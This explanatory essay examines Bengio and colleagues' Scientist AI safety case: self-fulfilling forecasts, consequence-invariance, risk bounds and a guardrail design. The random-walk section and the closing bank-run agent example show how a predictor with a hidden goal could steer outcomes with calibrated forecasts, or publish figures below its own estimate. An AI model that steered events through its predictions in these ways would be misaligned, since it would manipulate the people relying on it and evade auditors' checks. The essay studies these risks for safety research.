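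But Bengio and colleagues state that their framework assumes silence is the cautious choice, and that the threshold needs a separate analysis when silence carries a risk. Suppose depositors are so nervous that the chance of a run is 95% if no forecast appears. Publishing a forecast of 90% would then lower the chance of a run, so the guardrail would allow it, even though a forecast of 10% would also have been accurate if published. Only the scaffold's choice among fixed points could prevent the 90% forecast from being published.

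Harm could also build up over many releases that each stay below the threshold. If ten forecasts each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.4 and their effects added up, the disaster's probability would rise from 1% to 36%. The safety case therefore sets a second limit on the total extra risk over the whole period of use. It assumes that a perfect posterior, checked one release at a time, would stay within that limit, and it suggests dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases.

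### What consequence-invariance requires

An audited scaffold offers little protection if the predictor distorts its estimates to bring about an outcome it favors. To keep training from creating such a preference, Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in the training objective, the update rule or the selection among saved versions of the network reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out the outer loop that led learners to manipulate in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. It also rules out the editor's practice of keeping whichever version of the software sold more newspapers. The predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own forecasts.

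Bengio would also rule out anticipated feedback. A system that never interacts with the world during training could still infer from its world model that a biased answer would reduce its later errors, perhaps by persuading engineers to give it more computing power. An objective that counted those later errors would reward the bias.

The formal version of the requirement uses symmetries. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin next year. Nothing in the past distinguishes heads from tails, so swapping the labels in every possible future would not change any prior probability. A predictor that gives heads 50% gives the same answer after the swap. One that gives heads 70% gives heads 30% after the swap, so it favours one of two futures that are equivalent under the prior.

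Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this property. A predictor that answers 50% to everything also has it, so the property doesn't guarantee accuracy. It also restricts forecasts only through symmetries that preserve the prior. Simply swapping runs and survivals at the newspaper's bank doesn't restrict the forecast, because the two weren't equally likely under the prior.

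### Steering a random walk with forecasts that come true

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor publishes a forecast of the chance that the next step is to the right. If the forecast is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual chance. A lower forecast makes the actual chance 25%, and a higher one makes it 75%. Every forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore a fixed point, so the predictor can choose among many honest forecasts at every turn.

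Suppose a predictor publishes 75% whenever the marker is to the left of position 10, 25% whenever it is to the right, and 50% at 10. Each forecast is correct, yet to the left of 10 the marker takes three steps right for every step left, so it drifts towards 10 by half a step per turn and arrives after 20 turns on average. After 100 turns, it has about a 96% chance of being within two steps of position 10. If the predictor had published 50% every time, that chance would be about 15%.

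An auditor would find perfect calibration in both cases, and a proper score would not stop the steering. Under the quadratic score, forecasts of 25% and 75% both average 0.625, while a forecast of 50% averages 0.5. The score therefore rewards moving the probability away from 50%, but the reward is the same in either direction. A predictor with a hidden goal could choose the direction every time without lowering its score.

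Consequence-invariance restricts this choice by means of a mirror symmetry. The relabelling swaps left and right in the random draws and replaces each published forecast p with 1 − p. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the marker's position. The steering predictor publishes 75% at position 5, so the symmetry requires it to publish 25% at −5, but it publishes 75% there too. At position 0 the symmetry permits only 50%, and the steering predictor again publishes 75%. No invariant predictor can therefore follow a policy that pulls the marker to 10 from every side.

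Bengio and colleagues state two limits to this protection. First, position 0 is its own mirror image, so an invariant predictor may pull the marker back to 0 from both sides and hold it there. Second, the protection grows with the number of symmetries that move the target and that the predictor's language can express, but they don't analyse this.

The mirror symmetry does not prevent steering towards some other targets. An invariant predictor could publish 50% at 0. It could then pull the marker towards 10 whenever it is on the right and towards −10 whenever it is on the left. Chance would decide the side, but the marker would reliably end up about ten steps from where it started. If both places were equally harmful, the symmetry would not help.

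More symmetries give more protection. Suppose the marker moves around a circle, and a random draw after deployment sets its starting point. Every rotation of the circle is then a valid relabelling, so an invariant predictor cannot steer the marker towards any particular place.

The mirror argument also assumes that the prior gives each possible set of published forecasts the same probability as its mirror image. If the prior instead gave probability 1 to the predictor publishing the forecasts that lead to position 10, the posterior would predict exactly those forecasts and their effects. It would then count as consequence-invariant while steering the marker to 10. The prize-winning comment on the Predict-O-Matic describes a similar case, in which a machine's sinister model of itself stays accurate because the machine acts on it.

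### How rare are dangerous predictors?

A half-trained network makes lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require only the training process, not the network, to be consequence-invariant. The process must treat mirror-image predictors alike, but it can still produce a predictor that leans one way, just as a fair coin lands on one side. They then argue that a dangerous lean is very unlikely.

They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than the overall limit, compared with releasing nothing. They then sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The central theorem is

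probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is that the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands that training might have reached can't be higher. The bound holds at every step of training, even if the network hasn't converged. But nobody can compute C or R in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so the argument for safety depends on the reasons for thinking that they are small.

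To explain why R should be small, Bengio compares a harmful plan to a game of Go in which only one move in 100 is good. A player choosing 100 moves at random would have one chance in 10²⁰⁰ of getting them all right. The safety case applies similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the predictors in the band would make all 10,000.

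Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the illustration is a poor guide to real networks, because their mistakes often share a cause. A guardrail that generally underestimated emotional harm could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one flaw. If one predictor in 100 had the flaw, about 1% of predictors would be dangerous.

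They reply that such a broad flaw would raise the loss, because training must give real weight to questions about safety. The flawed predictor would therefore tend to fall into a different band from the accurate ones. This is reassuring for a predictor that has reached a low loss, but R is the worst share in any band, including the high-loss ones. In an appendix, they give a sharper bound that treats each band separately. They also concede there that the rarity could disappear if dangerous errors lie along directions in which networks can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

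Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect C to be small. If the training signal doesn't depend on the effects of a predictor's answers, training can favour dangerous predictors only when being dangerous happens to correlate with something the signal does depend on, such as fit to the data. This argument is plausible but still informal.

| Part of the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the model |
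| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, given a finite C |
| R is small for realistic harms | Argued informally |
| C is small | Argued informally |
| The posterior behind the guardrail stays within the overall risk limit | Assumed |
| The prior and the data collection favour no outcome | Assumed |

A weaker result does not depend on the claims about C and R. If training converges on the posterior, and the posterior is safe when used with the guardrail, then the fully trained system approaches the same level of safety. The result does not establish what a partly trained system might do.

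The bound also suggests an experiment in which researchers train many networks, group those with similar losses and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because dangerous predictors could be too rare to appear in a sample yet still too common for safety.

### Who writes the rule, and who picks the data

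Moving the choice into the scaffold requires people to write down their preferences. The pollster's forecasts of 35%, 50% and 65% for candidate A would each come true if published. The scaffold can't rank them by expected harm unless someone specifies which candidate's victory counts as harmful. It could instead follow Simon's result and publish a correct forecast that leaves the winner unchanged. The predictor could estimate who would have won anyway by considering an intervention in which no forecast is published. This rule is reasonable, but someone still has to decide to adopt it.

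Bengio and colleagues accept that the scaffold steers events when it makes such a choice. They defend this by arguing that the criteria are explicit and open to audit, unlike a preference hidden in a network's weights. This is an advantage because people can dispute a written rule and change it, but it also makes control of the rule valuable. When an audience member raised human values, Bengio said that defining right and wrong should be a social choice, ideally a democratic one. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he now thought a small group using AI to seize power was probably more likely than people losing control of AI. LawZero acknowledges that the safety case doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

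A preference could also enter through the prior, though the team intends to use one that favours short theories. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable at the outset. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions. These are good arguments against elaborate hidden agendas, but they are weaker against a simple bias. A slight tendency to predict calm, for example, might take only a few bits to describe and could still determine which fixed points the predictor finds.

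Data collection is a further difficulty because the restrictions apply to only one training run at a time. The results of a predictor's forecasts can't influence the current run, but the next run may include them as ordinary observations. In the bank example, repeated retraining on such results moved the forecast to 10% or 90%, although training never rewarded either figure. Causal notation offers some protection. If the records show which figure the newspaper printed, the next predictor can learn how depositors respond to that figure, instead of treating the result as a fact about the bank alone. But if the newspaper has only ever printed 90%, the records contain no direct evidence of what would follow a forecast of 10%. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding toy situations to the training data in which forecasts influence outcomes. Experiments would be needed to find out whether lessons from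 these situations carry over to real cases such as a bank run.

The safety case also does not cover situations in which several Scientist AI predictors influence each other's outcomes, or in which someone has selected data to make the posterior harmful.

### Building and testing the system

Wiblin reports that critics doubt Scientist AI would be as technically solid in practice as on paper, and think it may arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio replied that the stakes justify trying several approaches even if none is guaranteed to work. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it has no bearing on whether the safety argument is correct.

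Bengio also believes the design might be more capable than present systems, because training concentrates on what is true. Wiblin was sceptical, since AI companies would presumably be investing in the idea if he were right. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. The mathematics has since appeared, but it includes no measurement of capability. Bengio and colleagues argue that the relabelled data retain everything needed to predict the next word, but say they have not verified this empirically.

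Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of a statement might drift inside the system. If "harm" came to cover only physical injury, for example, the guardrail would give accurate probabilities for the wrong event and approve replies that damaged users' mental health. He proposed tests that compare the system's understanding of such statements with that of an ordinary language model. Similar tests could check whether its answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated.

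LawZero plans to test the components at increasing scales, according to Fornasiere and colleagues. The 2026 safety case proposes experiments but reports no results from a working Scientist AI. No one has yet shown that a large network trained as it describes would meet the conditions of its theorems.

The design may also change before anyone completes those tests. Bengio told Wiblin that his next step after the guardrail is an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees, because customers want AI that acts. One could ask the honest predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose actions based on the answers. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover such agents. If the newspaper built one and gave it only the goal of preventing a run, the agent would print a forecast of about 1%, because that would bring the actual chance down to about 8%,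 lower than any honest forecast would. The newspaper would then be publishing a figure well below the predictor's own estimate, even though the predictor had answered every question honestly.
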